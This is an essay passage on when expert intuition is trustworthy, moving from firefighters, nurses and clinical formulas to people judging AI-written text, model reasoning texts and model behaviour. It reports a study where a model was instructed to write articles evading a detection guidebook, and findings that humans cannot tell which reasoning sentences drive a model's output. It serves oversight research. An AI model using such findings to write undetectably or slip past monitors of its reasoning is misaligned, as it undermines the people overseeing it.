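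But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. The woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope. He had not thought of it because firefighters no longer regarded ropes as a main rescue tool. Through mental simulation he had found the flaws in two options but missed the flaw in the third, and he could not simulate an option that never came to mind. Strong chess players can miss a short solution for a similar reason.

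#### What the commanders recognised

In one case, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and he noticed that the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that he was reacting to a mismatch, because a fire that hot should have been louder and should have responded to the water. Their explanation is plausible, but they worked it out after learning where the fire was.

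Some of the commanders' skill was perceptual in the narrow sense. For instance, a roof that is about to give way feels spongy underfoot, but to an inexperienced firefighter every roof can feel spongy. Firefighters can't follow a written rule such as "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" until they have walked on enough roofs to tell a failing one from a sound one.

In other cases, the commanders relied on causal knowledge that they could explain. One sent a hose crew in through the front of a house without considering the back, where they might have reached the fire faster. When the interviewers pressed him, he said that spraying from the back would have driven the fire further into the house. Another, at a chemical plant, cooled the storage tanks with water before switching to foam, because using both at once would have diluted the foam. He judged when the tanks were cool enough from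 the steam and heat waves coming off them, so he relied on a trained eye as well as causal knowledge. The model therefore supports only a broad version of the pattern view, in which the patterns commanders recognise include causes as well as sights and sounds.

### What interviews with nurses recovered

The other famous success of this research is Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study of how neonatal nurses spotted infections. It used cognitive task analysis, a type of interview that takes an expert through a particular incident step by step. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same approach to study necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that threatens premature babies and kills 20 to 40% of the infants who develop it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system.

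Nursing textbooks listed the signs of the disease, but they concentrated on the abdomen and often didn't separate early signs from late ones. Militello assembled a more useful guide from interviews with 19 nurses at three hospitals. An experienced nurse who sees one or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, starts looking for more. If two or more of these appear with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, the nurse will usually alert a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means the baby needs help at once.

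Much of what the nurses knew could therefore fit on a page, as could much of what chick sexers knew. But one of the signs of infection the guide lists is the "look of the baby", and a new nurse will still have to learn from experience what a sick baby looks like.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 nurses whom managers had nominated as experts and the five with less experience. Those five had all been nurses for at least two years, which may be long enough to learn the strategies, and five people are too few to reveal modest differences. *From beginner to expert*, a larger interview and observation study of critical-care nurses, did find that nurses at different levels of skill noticed and responded to different things.

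### The limits of interviews and reputations

An expert interviewed about a past incident relies on memory and already knows the outcome. A nurse who worried about ten babies may best remember the one who turned out to be ill. Militello partly guarded against this by also asking the nurses about wrong hunches and missed cases. Even so, a collection of incidents can't show how often hunches are right.

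The fire study has further weaknesses. Klein and colleagues did not measure whether different people would classify the decisions the same way, and they studied how commanders decided without assessing whether the decisions were correct. They also had no comparison group of inexperienced commanders, so the interviews cannot show that novices decide differently. The researchers acknowledged some of these limits and presented their data as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

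Choosing experts by reputation causes a separate problem. Kahneman and Klein say that researchers in this tradition usually rely on the judgment of colleagues. A captain counts as an expert if others say that a fire would not have spread so far if that captain had been in charge. This is reasonable where colleagues can see the results, but they may also be impressed by confidence or seniority. In Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka's study of diagnosis, doctors with outstanding reputations reasoned no differently from the others. Even a justified reputation only means that someone is better than their colleagues, who might all do worse than a formula.

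#### Hunches recorded in advance

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by recording hunches before anyone knows the outcome. The review *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found that nurses often reported worry before a patient's vital signs changed, but all of its evidence was retrospective. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) therefore asked nurses on four hospital wards to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and to update the rating if their worry changed. The nurses rated more than 31,000 patient-shifts.

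The nurses identified 492 possible cases of deterioration. Reviewers who did not know the original ratings confirmed 380 of these cases, or 77%. They confirmed 68% of the cases identified by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of the rest. The researchers also treated the nurses' worry as an alarm with three levels and tested how well it predicted transfers to intensive care. It scored 0.92 on the scale used for the pooled pigeons, who scored 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. That is better than most published warning systems based on vital signs, although those systems were tested on other patients.

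Transfers to intensive care are rare, so even among patients with the highest worry rating, only 5.8% were moved there within a day, compared with a baseline of 0.15%. A worried nurse also usually calls a doctor, and the call may itself make a transfer more likely, so the ratings may have partly predicted the results of the nurses' own actions. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the nurses were recognising patterns or reasoning from what they knew.

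Doctors' gut feelings about sick children have a more mixed record. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that a clinician's feeling that a feverish child was seriously ill had limited value in predicting serious bacterial infection, especially when it came from a junior doctor. A feeling of reassurance was more useful for predicting that the child had no such infection. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* describes a study in which acting on gut feelings could have caught two of six missed cases of serious illness but would also have raised 44 false alarms. Only about 4% of the extra alarms would have been right, though many parents would accept that rate.

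*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* tested whether gut feeling adds anything to what a doctor can write down. Among children with coughs and similar infections, gut feeling considered alone was related to later hospital admission, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for wheezing and for the skin being drawn in between the ribs. In these cases, the doctors' intuition seems to have been a response to signs that a textbook could list. Studies in Belgium and Denmark did find links between gut feeling and serious illness, so the result may not hold everywhere.

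### Clinicians against simple formulas

The sceptical tradition began with a short book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, published in 1954. As Kahneman and Klein recount, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared people's predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the people were clinical psychologists, and they predicted outcomes such as success at college and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought this was partly because the clinicians neglected base rates, the same mistake that made Ben overconfident at the second car dealer.

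Later research supported Meehl, though less dramatically. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. So the clinicians matched or beat the formulas in more than half of the studies. But a formula that only matches a clinician is usually cheaper, and it always gives the same answer for the same data.

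#### Models of the judges themselves

Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much that consistency helps. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. All 861 patients had independent diagnoses. Goldberg used statistics to estimate how much weight each clinician gave to each scale, then built a formula for each clinician that applied those weights. When he tested both on new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

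This is possible, even though each formula contained only what the clinician had put into it, because people are inconsistent. A clinician who sees the same profile twice may call it psychotic one day and neurotic the next, but the formula gives the same answer both times.

Suppose a clinician's method would correlate .40 with the true diagnosis if she applied it perfectly. But only half of the variation in her judgments comes from the method, and the other half comes from mood, tiredness and other factors unrelated to the patient. Her judgments will then correlate with the diagnosis at .40 × √0.5, or about .28. A formula that captures her method and leaves out those other factors will correlate with the diagnosis at .40.

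Goldberg's result also poses a problem for the pattern view. Clinicians often believe that they respond to the whole profile and see combinations that no sum of separate scores could capture. If they had seen many such combinations correctly, the formulas would have missed that information and done worse than the clinicians. Evidently, the clinicians lost more through inconsistency than they gained from seeing patterns. The test was narrow, however, because the clinicians saw only test scores, and a clinician who meets a patient has much more to notice.

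#### Political forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years collecting long-term forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated and experienced specialists. The specialists did no better than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because large historical events depend on too many accidents. They ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls.

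Their conclusion may well be right for forecasts many years ahead, but it goes a little further than Tetlock's result supports. Experts would also fail to beat novices if politics were somewhat predictable but nobody got feedback soon enough to learn how to predict it. A forecaster who waits ten years for each answer will get only a few in a career. Either way, the specialists' factual knowledge did not help them with these forecasts. This counts against the rival view as much as against the pattern view, because organised knowledge is no more useful than recognition when neither can predict the outcome.

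### How well professionals judge their own accuracy

Professions also differ widely in calibration. *How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts* summarises earlier research in which meteorologists and bridge players were comparatively well calibrated, while physicians and lawyers tended not to be. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* cites evidence of overconfidence among doctors in dermatology, pathology, radiology and internal medicine, and adds that doctors' confidence sometimes has little relation to whether their diagnoses are correct.

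The difference between these professions probably comes from feedback rather than intelligence or years of study. A meteorologist who forecasts a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes another forecast. A lawyer may wait years for a verdict and never learn how a different argument would have gone. But this comparison is rough, since tomorrow's rain may also be easier to predict than the outcome of a trial.

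Comparing experts and non-experts on the same questions avoids that difficulty. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts and 1,459 non-experts forecast four outcomes, giving for each a range they were 75% sure would contain the true figure. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would be right about three of the four on average. The experts averaged 1.82 (about 46%), the non-experts 0.49 (12%), and the 434 non-experts who were good with numbers 0.68. The experts were much better but still clearly overconfident. However, all four questions were about one pandemic, so a single surprise could have made several answers wrong.

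#### Knowing what one does not know

An expert can be less overconfident than a novice without being any better at spotting mistakes. Suppose an expert and a novice answer the same 100 questions. The expert is 80% sure of every answer and gets 75 right. The novice is 70% sure of every answer and gets 50 right. The expert is overconfident by 5 percentage points and the novice by 20. But both are as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, and the expert is more confident than the novice when wrong.

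Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, found something similar in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts. They also scored about as low as non-experts on resolution, which corresponds to the discrimination part of the Brier score. *The overconfidence game*, an article from the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the work, says experts may be less overconfident because they get more answers right.

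*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports that people who did better on a knowledge test were also better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The people who did worst had little insight into their answers, but they weren't especially confident. This conflicts with Han and Dunning's result on resolution, possibly because the questions or participants differed.

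Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that people with real expertise were less likely to claim knowledge they did not have, but people who saw themselves as experts were more likely to. A moderate level of knowledge may be the most dangerous. *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence* (2024) describes research by Lackner and colleagues in which people who knew a moderate amount about science were the most likely to give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they didn't know.

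These results don't support the claim that experts are reliably better calibrated. Experts' confidence often matches their accuracy more closely, but this is partly because they make fewer errors of any kind. Most of this recent work also tests knowledge that people can state, so it provides little evidence about whether a radiologist or a fire commander can tell a good hunch from a bad one.

### The two conditions for skilled intuition

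Daniel Kahneman, who belonged to the sceptical tradition, and Gary Klein, who had led the fire study, spent several years trying to work out when each side was right. They began from Simon's view that intuition is recognition, which implies that people can have skilled intuitions only if there is something to recognise and they have had a chance to learn it.

The first condition is therefore an environment with valid cues. Validity is the degree to which cues predict the outcomes being judged. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a baby with an infection probably changes in some way before the symptoms are obvious. Share prices are different because, if public information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. High validity doesn't require certainty, though. A good poker player loses many hands but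 can still learn which bets pay off over time.

The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which requires long practice with quick, clear feedback. A firefighter may know house fires very well but have no experience of a skyscraper whose steel frame has lost its fireproofing. There may be valid cues that such a building is about to collapse, but the firefighter has had no chance to learn them.

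The two conditions explain much of the conflicting evidence. James Shanteau had earlier reviewed research on many professions and found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. The professions in the first group tend to offer more predictable outcomes and better feedback. Kahneman and Klein think formulas beat people mainly where cues are weak, because statistics can detect a weak cue and a formula applies it consistently. People usually find simple, strong cues themselves.

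If researchers call an environment valid only after they have seen experts succeed in it, their reasoning is circular and the theory can't be proved wrong. They need to measure validity separately, for example by checking whether a statistical model can predict the outcomes from the same cues. The same check would be useful before trusting anyone's intuitions about AI systems.

#### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

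Feedback can be quick and clear and still mislead. Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and many of them became ill because he had infected them.

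From his own point of view, the physician had everything a learner needs, since he made many predictions, soon found out what happened, and was often right. His colleagues would have had good reason to call him an expert. He could have discovered the truth only by also predicting outcomes for patients he did not touch. The same problem arises in a much milder form with the worried nurses, because calling a doctor can help bring about the transfer that seems to confirm their worry.

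#### Expertise in only part of a job

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge correctly that a company's sales will grow but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

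People find it hard to see where their own skill ends, partly because they get better feedback on some judgments than on others. Psychotherapists, for example, soon learn how a patient responds within a session, but may never find out how the patient is doing ten years later. Their success in judging immediate responses can make them confident about judging long-term outcomes. Klein has found less overconfidence among engineers, logistics specialists and weather forecasters, who often refuse to give an opinion outside their own area. He suggests that they have learned the limits of their competence through clear feedback and personal consequences for mistakes.

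#### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

A correct intuition and a mistaken one feel the same. Shane Frederick demonstrated this with a puzzle. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat's price is $1 higher than the ball's. The task is to work out the price of the ball. Almost everyone immediately thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT got it wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective ones, although they could have caught the mistake with a few seconds of checking.

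Experience and feedback don't necessarily remove the feeling of certainty. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless. He accepted the statistics but felt just as certain about the next candidate, and later called this the "illusion of validity".

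Experts can often tell that a situation is unusual, as the firefighter did when the house went quiet. Kahneman and Klein argue that people have no comparable skill at detecting where their own intuitions come from. They advise ignoring how confident someone feels and asking instead whether the environment has valid cues and whether that person has had a real chance to learn them.

### Where Kahneman and Klein still differ

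Kahneman and Klein explained their remaining disagreements more plainly in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly. Klein, the defender of intuition, still said that people should never act on a gut feeling without first examining it, and Kahneman, the sceptic, accepted that someone under time pressure has to follow intuition. They differed more over unusual problems, such as whether to buy another company. Klein thought such decisions have enough structure for executives to learn something from their intuitions. Kahneman would trust intuition much less when a problem is nearly unique, because nobody has had practice with it.

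They also disagreed about checklists. Klein approves of them for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, but is less enthusiastic about them in complex or ambiguous situations. He argues that a checklist can specify what to do if a condition holds, but that it takes expertise to judge whether it holds, as in the spongy roof example. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in unpredictable situations, because a checklist may stop them from becoming overconfident. The two were partly talking about different things. Klein had in mind lists of actions for an expert to take, while Kahneman wanted lists of questions about the decision process, such as whether several pieces of evidence all come from the same source.

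Kahneman and Klein also disagree about formal methods. When an organisation struggles to introduce a formula or another formal aid, Kahneman usually sees an obstacle to overcome, and Klein sees a reason to doubt the method. They do agree on the "premortem", Klein's technique in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why.

The hardest disagreement to settle is about when to consult intuition. Kahneman advises waiting until as much information as possible has been gathered, since an early guess can distort everything that follows. Klein worries that procedures for preventing errors can also prevent insights, and thinks experts need a quick first impression to know which information to gather. First impressions play a similar role in the holistic model of X-ray reading, but a radiologist who follows a wrong one can go back and search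 the rest of the image, while an executive who settles on a price for a company too early may see all the evidence differently from then on.

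## People judging what AI systems write

People who use a chatbot at work every day read a lot of AI-written text and know where it came from. This gives them roughly the practice at recognising AI text that Kahneman and Klein think skilled intuition requires. They learn much less about how a model produces the text, because they never find out which part of its reasoning led to an answer, and may not even find out that the answer was wrong. Someone could therefore be excellent at recognising AI text but no better than chance at understanding how a model produced it.

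### Who can recognise AI-written text

Most people can't reliably tell whether an AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written, summarises six earlier experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were written by an AI. They were right 50 to 52% of the time. In other research, training raised people's accuracy on text from GPT-3, an early language model, to only about 55%. With poems, readers were right 46.6% of the time, and they rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

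*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found a few people who do far better. The researchers collected 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had language models write 150 others with the same titles and subtitles. Readers judged the articles in five rounds of 60, without being told which answers were right. For each article they said whether a person or an AI had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the clues they used and explained their decision in a paragraph.

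GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first round. Five readers who often used language models for writing or editing did very well, while four who used them rarely, or only for other purposes, did little better than chance.

| First round | Four non-experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 51.7% or 52.5% | 4.0% or 3.3% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

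The false-alarm rates differ slightly between the paper's table (the first figure in each pair) and its text. The experts' individual scores average 3.3%, so the text is probably right about them, and the difference is too small to affect any conclusion. The confidence ratings matter more, because they would have been little help in choosing a judge. The non-experts felt almost as sure as the experts, but they were right about 52% of the time, compared with about 95% for the experts.

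The experts' majority vote was right about every article in the first round and wrong about only one of the 300 overall.

#### How the five experts qualified

Russell and colleagues selected their five frequent users through testing. They began with five people of varied backgrounds. Four did badly, but the fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect. To find more people like this, they recruited ten freelancers who also had experience editing such text and gave them five articles, each of which at least three of the original readers had got wrong. Five of the freelancers got at least four right and went on to judge the remaining first-round articles. Four of those reached the required 90% and joined the original top scorer.

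The 92.7% is therefore partly a product of selection, since anyone who scored below 90% on those same articles was not in the group. The later rounds, which used new articles, are a fairer test. These averages come from the experts' individual scores:

| Round | Source of the AI articles | Average hit rate | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% |
| 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% |
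| 3 | GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% |
| 4 | o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model | 79.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | o1-pro, with instructions to avoid sounding like an AI | 74.0% | 7.3% |

The skill is clearly real, and one person accounts for almost all of the drop in the last two rounds. But the study can't show how common the skill is among frequent users. Six of the ten freelancers failed to qualify, although the screening articles were so hard that some of the six might have done well on ordinary ones. Most of the experts also worked as editors, proofreaders or writers, so they may have been unusually close readers before they used a chatbot.

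#### What the experts noticed

Word choice came up in 53% of the experts' explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and originality in about a quarter each. The experts knew that the AI models of the time overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", often listed things in threes, and wrote quotations in which every speaker sounded the same.

The non-experts often looked at the same things as the experts but drew the wrong conclusion, much as the physics novices did. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true. Some of what separated the two groups could be stated in one sentence. For example, 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained the name Emily or Sarah, and only one of the five experts noticed.

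The experts relied on different clues, so they tended to make different mistakes. This is why their vote was so much better than most of their individual judgments. The same thing happened when researchers pooled the pigeons' answers about breast tissue.

Clues as specific as these can stop working when the writer changes. One expert relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude. When Claude wrote the articles, this expert's hit rate fell from 97% to 80%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 30%. Another expert had a hit rate of 93% over the first three rounds, but then caught only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro and none of those in the final round. The new model used contractions and slang, and this expert took informality as a sign of a human writer. Overall accuracy was still 58% in the fourth round and 48% in the fifth, because the expert rarely mistook human writing for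 AI writing. The expert received no feedback, and so had no way of discovering that the method had stopped working.

As a group, the experts sensed that the task had become harder. Their average confidence fell from 4.48 in the third round to 4.21 in the fourth, and in the fifth they gave 15% of their judgments the lowest possible confidence rating. This is some evidence of good calibration, though the small drop in the fourth round hardly reflects how badly one expert was doing.

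### Turning the experts' clues into a guidebook

After the fourth round, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, and organised the lists into a guidebook. It covered vocabulary, grammar, tone, introductions, conclusions and several other topics. The researchers then used it in two ways.

The researchers first gave the guide to o1-pro and told it to write articles that would fool a reader who was following the guide. In the fifth round, which used these articles, four of the five experts still caught between 87% and 100% of them, and the majority vote was right about all 60 articles in the round.

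Second, they gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and o1 and had them judge all 300 articles. The guidebook raised GPT-4o's hit rate from 71% to 76% when the model gave only a verdict, and from 42% to 78% when it also had to explain the verdict. With explanations, though, the false-alarm rate also rose, from 2% to 11%. The other model, o1, did worse with the guidebook than without it. Neither model came close to matching the experts' vote, and in the fifth round GPT-4o with the guidebook caught only one AI article in 30.

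Articles designed to avoid the guidebook's clues got past GPT-4o when it used the guidebook, but not past the experts whose clues the guidebook contained. This does not establish that the experts knew things they had not managed to write down. Their explanations show that many of the usual clues were still in the articles, so GPT-4o may simply have been bad at applying the advice. The chick-sexing experiment avoided this problem by giving the instructions to human beginners. Russell and colleagues did not, so their result is weaker evidence about whether the skill can be put into words.

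Some evidence suggests that beginners can learn to detect AI text from practice. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, told participants immediately after each answer whether it was right. These participants became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Many had started with false ideas about how rigid and how readable AI text would be. Chatbot users don't get this feedback when they come across an article by an unknown author.

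### Newer models as writers and judges

The guidebook experiment seems to have failed largely because GPT-4o was a weak judge. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. The prompt contained no guidebook but asked for a list of observations before the verdict. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o scored 55% at telling whether a person or an AI had written the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%. On a much larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people.

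These models gave reasons similar to the experts'. They cited hedged claims and openly stated morals as signs of AI, and precise technical detail as a sign of a person. The models are also far cheaper than the experts. At the rates Russell and colleagues paid, a vote by five experts costs about $14 per article, while GPT-6.1 Sol can judge 1,000 documents for $27.

The models' skill also depends on what they have seen before. Three of them correctly identified whether a text came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google at least about 98% of the time. But Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, and for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. For the 2026 texts, it usually named an older model from the same company. The expert who had never used Claude had similar but milder trouble.

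None of this shows whether people can still recognise AI text. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 AI models both write and judge texts, and found that newer models' writing was generally harder to detect. On average, the judges were right 80% of the time when the AI texts came from Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, and 73% when they came from Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) instead tested 1,054 people, who could not distinguish human news writing from that of any of six language models. But it was not a test of people who use AI heavily for writing, so it doesn't contradict Russell and colleagues.

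The experts' scores therefore apply to models from 2024. Heavy users may have kept up, since they have had two more years of exposure, or current models may fool them, as o1-pro fooled one expert. Finding out would take a new test with current models.

### Following a model's reasoning

Many AI models now produce a long reasoning text before they answer. It reads like someone thinking aloud, and some researchers have suggested monitoring it to find out what a model is doing. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influence later ones.

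To test whether one sentence in a reasoning text influenced a later one, the researchers deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else the same, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the original as depending on the deleted one. The model always produced its most likely continuation, so random variation could not cause the difference. They used another language model to judge whether the meaning had changed, and discarded borderline cases.

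In one example, a model works out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Readers must choose which of four earlier sentences the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depends on. The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model went on to consider what to find first instead. The sentence restating the problem is the obvious choice, since it mentions the 60 metres, but deleting it made no real difference, presumably because the model could still get that figure from the original question.

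Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions of this kind, all about simple school mathematics. To help them, each question showed how the later sentence would begin if the crucial sentence were missing. They could earn a bonus for a high score. On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best score was 48%. People who often used AI did no better than those who rarely used it, and neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference.

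Voting helped much less than it had with the articles. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time (the paper's abstract says 42%). Voting cancels out mistakes that people make independently, but not mistakes they share. Russell's experts used different clues and made different errors, whereas Levy's participants often agreed on a plausible story.

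Accuracy also differed widely between the two models in the study, which the average doesn't show. Participants were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% of the time about Qwen3-32B. The second figure is below chance, so with that model, relying on their sense of what followed from what led participants to do worse than guessing.

The test is harsh when the same information appears in two places, because it counts a sentence as influential only if deleting it changes what comes next. A reader who says that the 60 metres came from the restatement gets no credit, even though that is a sensible account of the logic. The result is good evidence that people can't predict what a model will do when its reasoning text changes, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the solution. Still, people who read such texts to monitor a model need to know what affects its output, and a sensible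 account of the logic may not tell them.

The study also does not show that people could never learn this skill. Participants received no feedback on their answers. Ordinary users get none either, because they have no chance to delete a sentence and see what changes, so it is not surprising that experience with AI made no difference here.

### Predicting a model's next answer

People might still learn to predict a model's behaviour without understanding the process, just as a sailor can predict a storm without knowing much physics. In an encouraging early study, *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people looked at pictures designed to fool image-recognition systems and guessed which label the system had given. They picked the system's label more often than chance. But they could do this by choosing whichever label on offer the picture most resembled, which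 is a different task from predicting which pictures a system will get wrong.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and asked whether they had changed their minds. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 types of task, including law, literature and logic puzzles.

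Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers focused on pairs that were likely to. When people did generalise, they seemed to treat the model like a person. We would expect a person who can work out an economic quantity to be able to do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 worked out the quantity and got the arithmetic wrong. It also solved one soccer puzzle about players swapping positions but failed a nearly identical one.

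Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched each model's actual performance. For each question, the score is:

- *b*, if the model answers correctly
- α × (1 − *b*), if it answers incorrectly

Here *b* is the person's belief that the model will be right, from 0 to 1, and α is how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to trust a right one. An α of 1 suits someone who will use the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, while 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure it is right. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

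GPT-4 scored best of the eight models with α at 1 (0.569) and worst with α at 99 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do more harm where mistakes are serious, because people trust it with questions it can't answer.

GPT-4's disadvantage was tiny, and people were badly overconfident about the wrong answers of all eight models. When α is 99, wrong answers count for so much that a model's score is close to the average chance people gave the model of being wrong on the questions it got wrong. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so people gave each of them roughly a 61 or 62% chance of being right on those questions.

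These beliefs were also estimates, because the researchers trained a small language model on the survey answers and used it to predict what people would believe about new pairs of questions. Survey participants had seen only one answer from an unnamed model, so the study doesn't show what an experienced user learns, only first impressions of models that are now old.

#### Do a model's explanations help?

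A model can also explain its answers, which might help people predict its next answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people and GPT-4. The yes-or-no questions required some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

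| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. Accuracy rose by two percentage points, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth describe the explanations as helpful, but people's accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly on two of the seven types of follow-up question, and the largest gain on any type was six points. Some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the same questions a second time, but the gap between confidence and accuracy still grew.

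Much of people's accuracy came from assuming that GPT-4 would give the same answer to the follow-up question. This worked well when the follow-up was close to the original, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?", where 82% of predictions were correct without an explanation. When the follow-up overturned an assumption in the original, only 36% were correct without an explanation and 40% with one.

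Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up, but could mislead them when it was persuasive but irrelevant. One participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply that the model would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations helped the models far more than they helped people, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time. Tests that use a language model in place of a human reader may therefore greatly overstate how much explanations help people.

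### Noticing when an answer is wrong

Users don't always need to predict a mistake if they can recognise it when it appears. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, call a failure visible if it shows in the conversation, for instance because the user objects, and invisible if the conversation seems to end well. In one common type of invisible failure, the user accepts a false but completely confident statement from the model.

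Potts and Sudhof studied about 27,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. The users had received free access in return for sharing their transcripts. The main results exclude two large batches of unusual conversations, leaving 20,969. Language models did all the labelling. One rated how skilfully the user had worked with the AI, on a four-level scale of "fluency", and others looked for failures.

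The most fluent users met more failures than the least fluent, but a much larger share of theirs were visible. Combining the reported percentages gives the following rates, in which "both" means that a conversation contained failures of each kind:

| Share of all conversations with | Most fluent | Least fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64% | 24% |
| Visible failure only | 38% | 3% |
| Both | 12% | 1% |
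| Invisible failure only | 14% | 21% |

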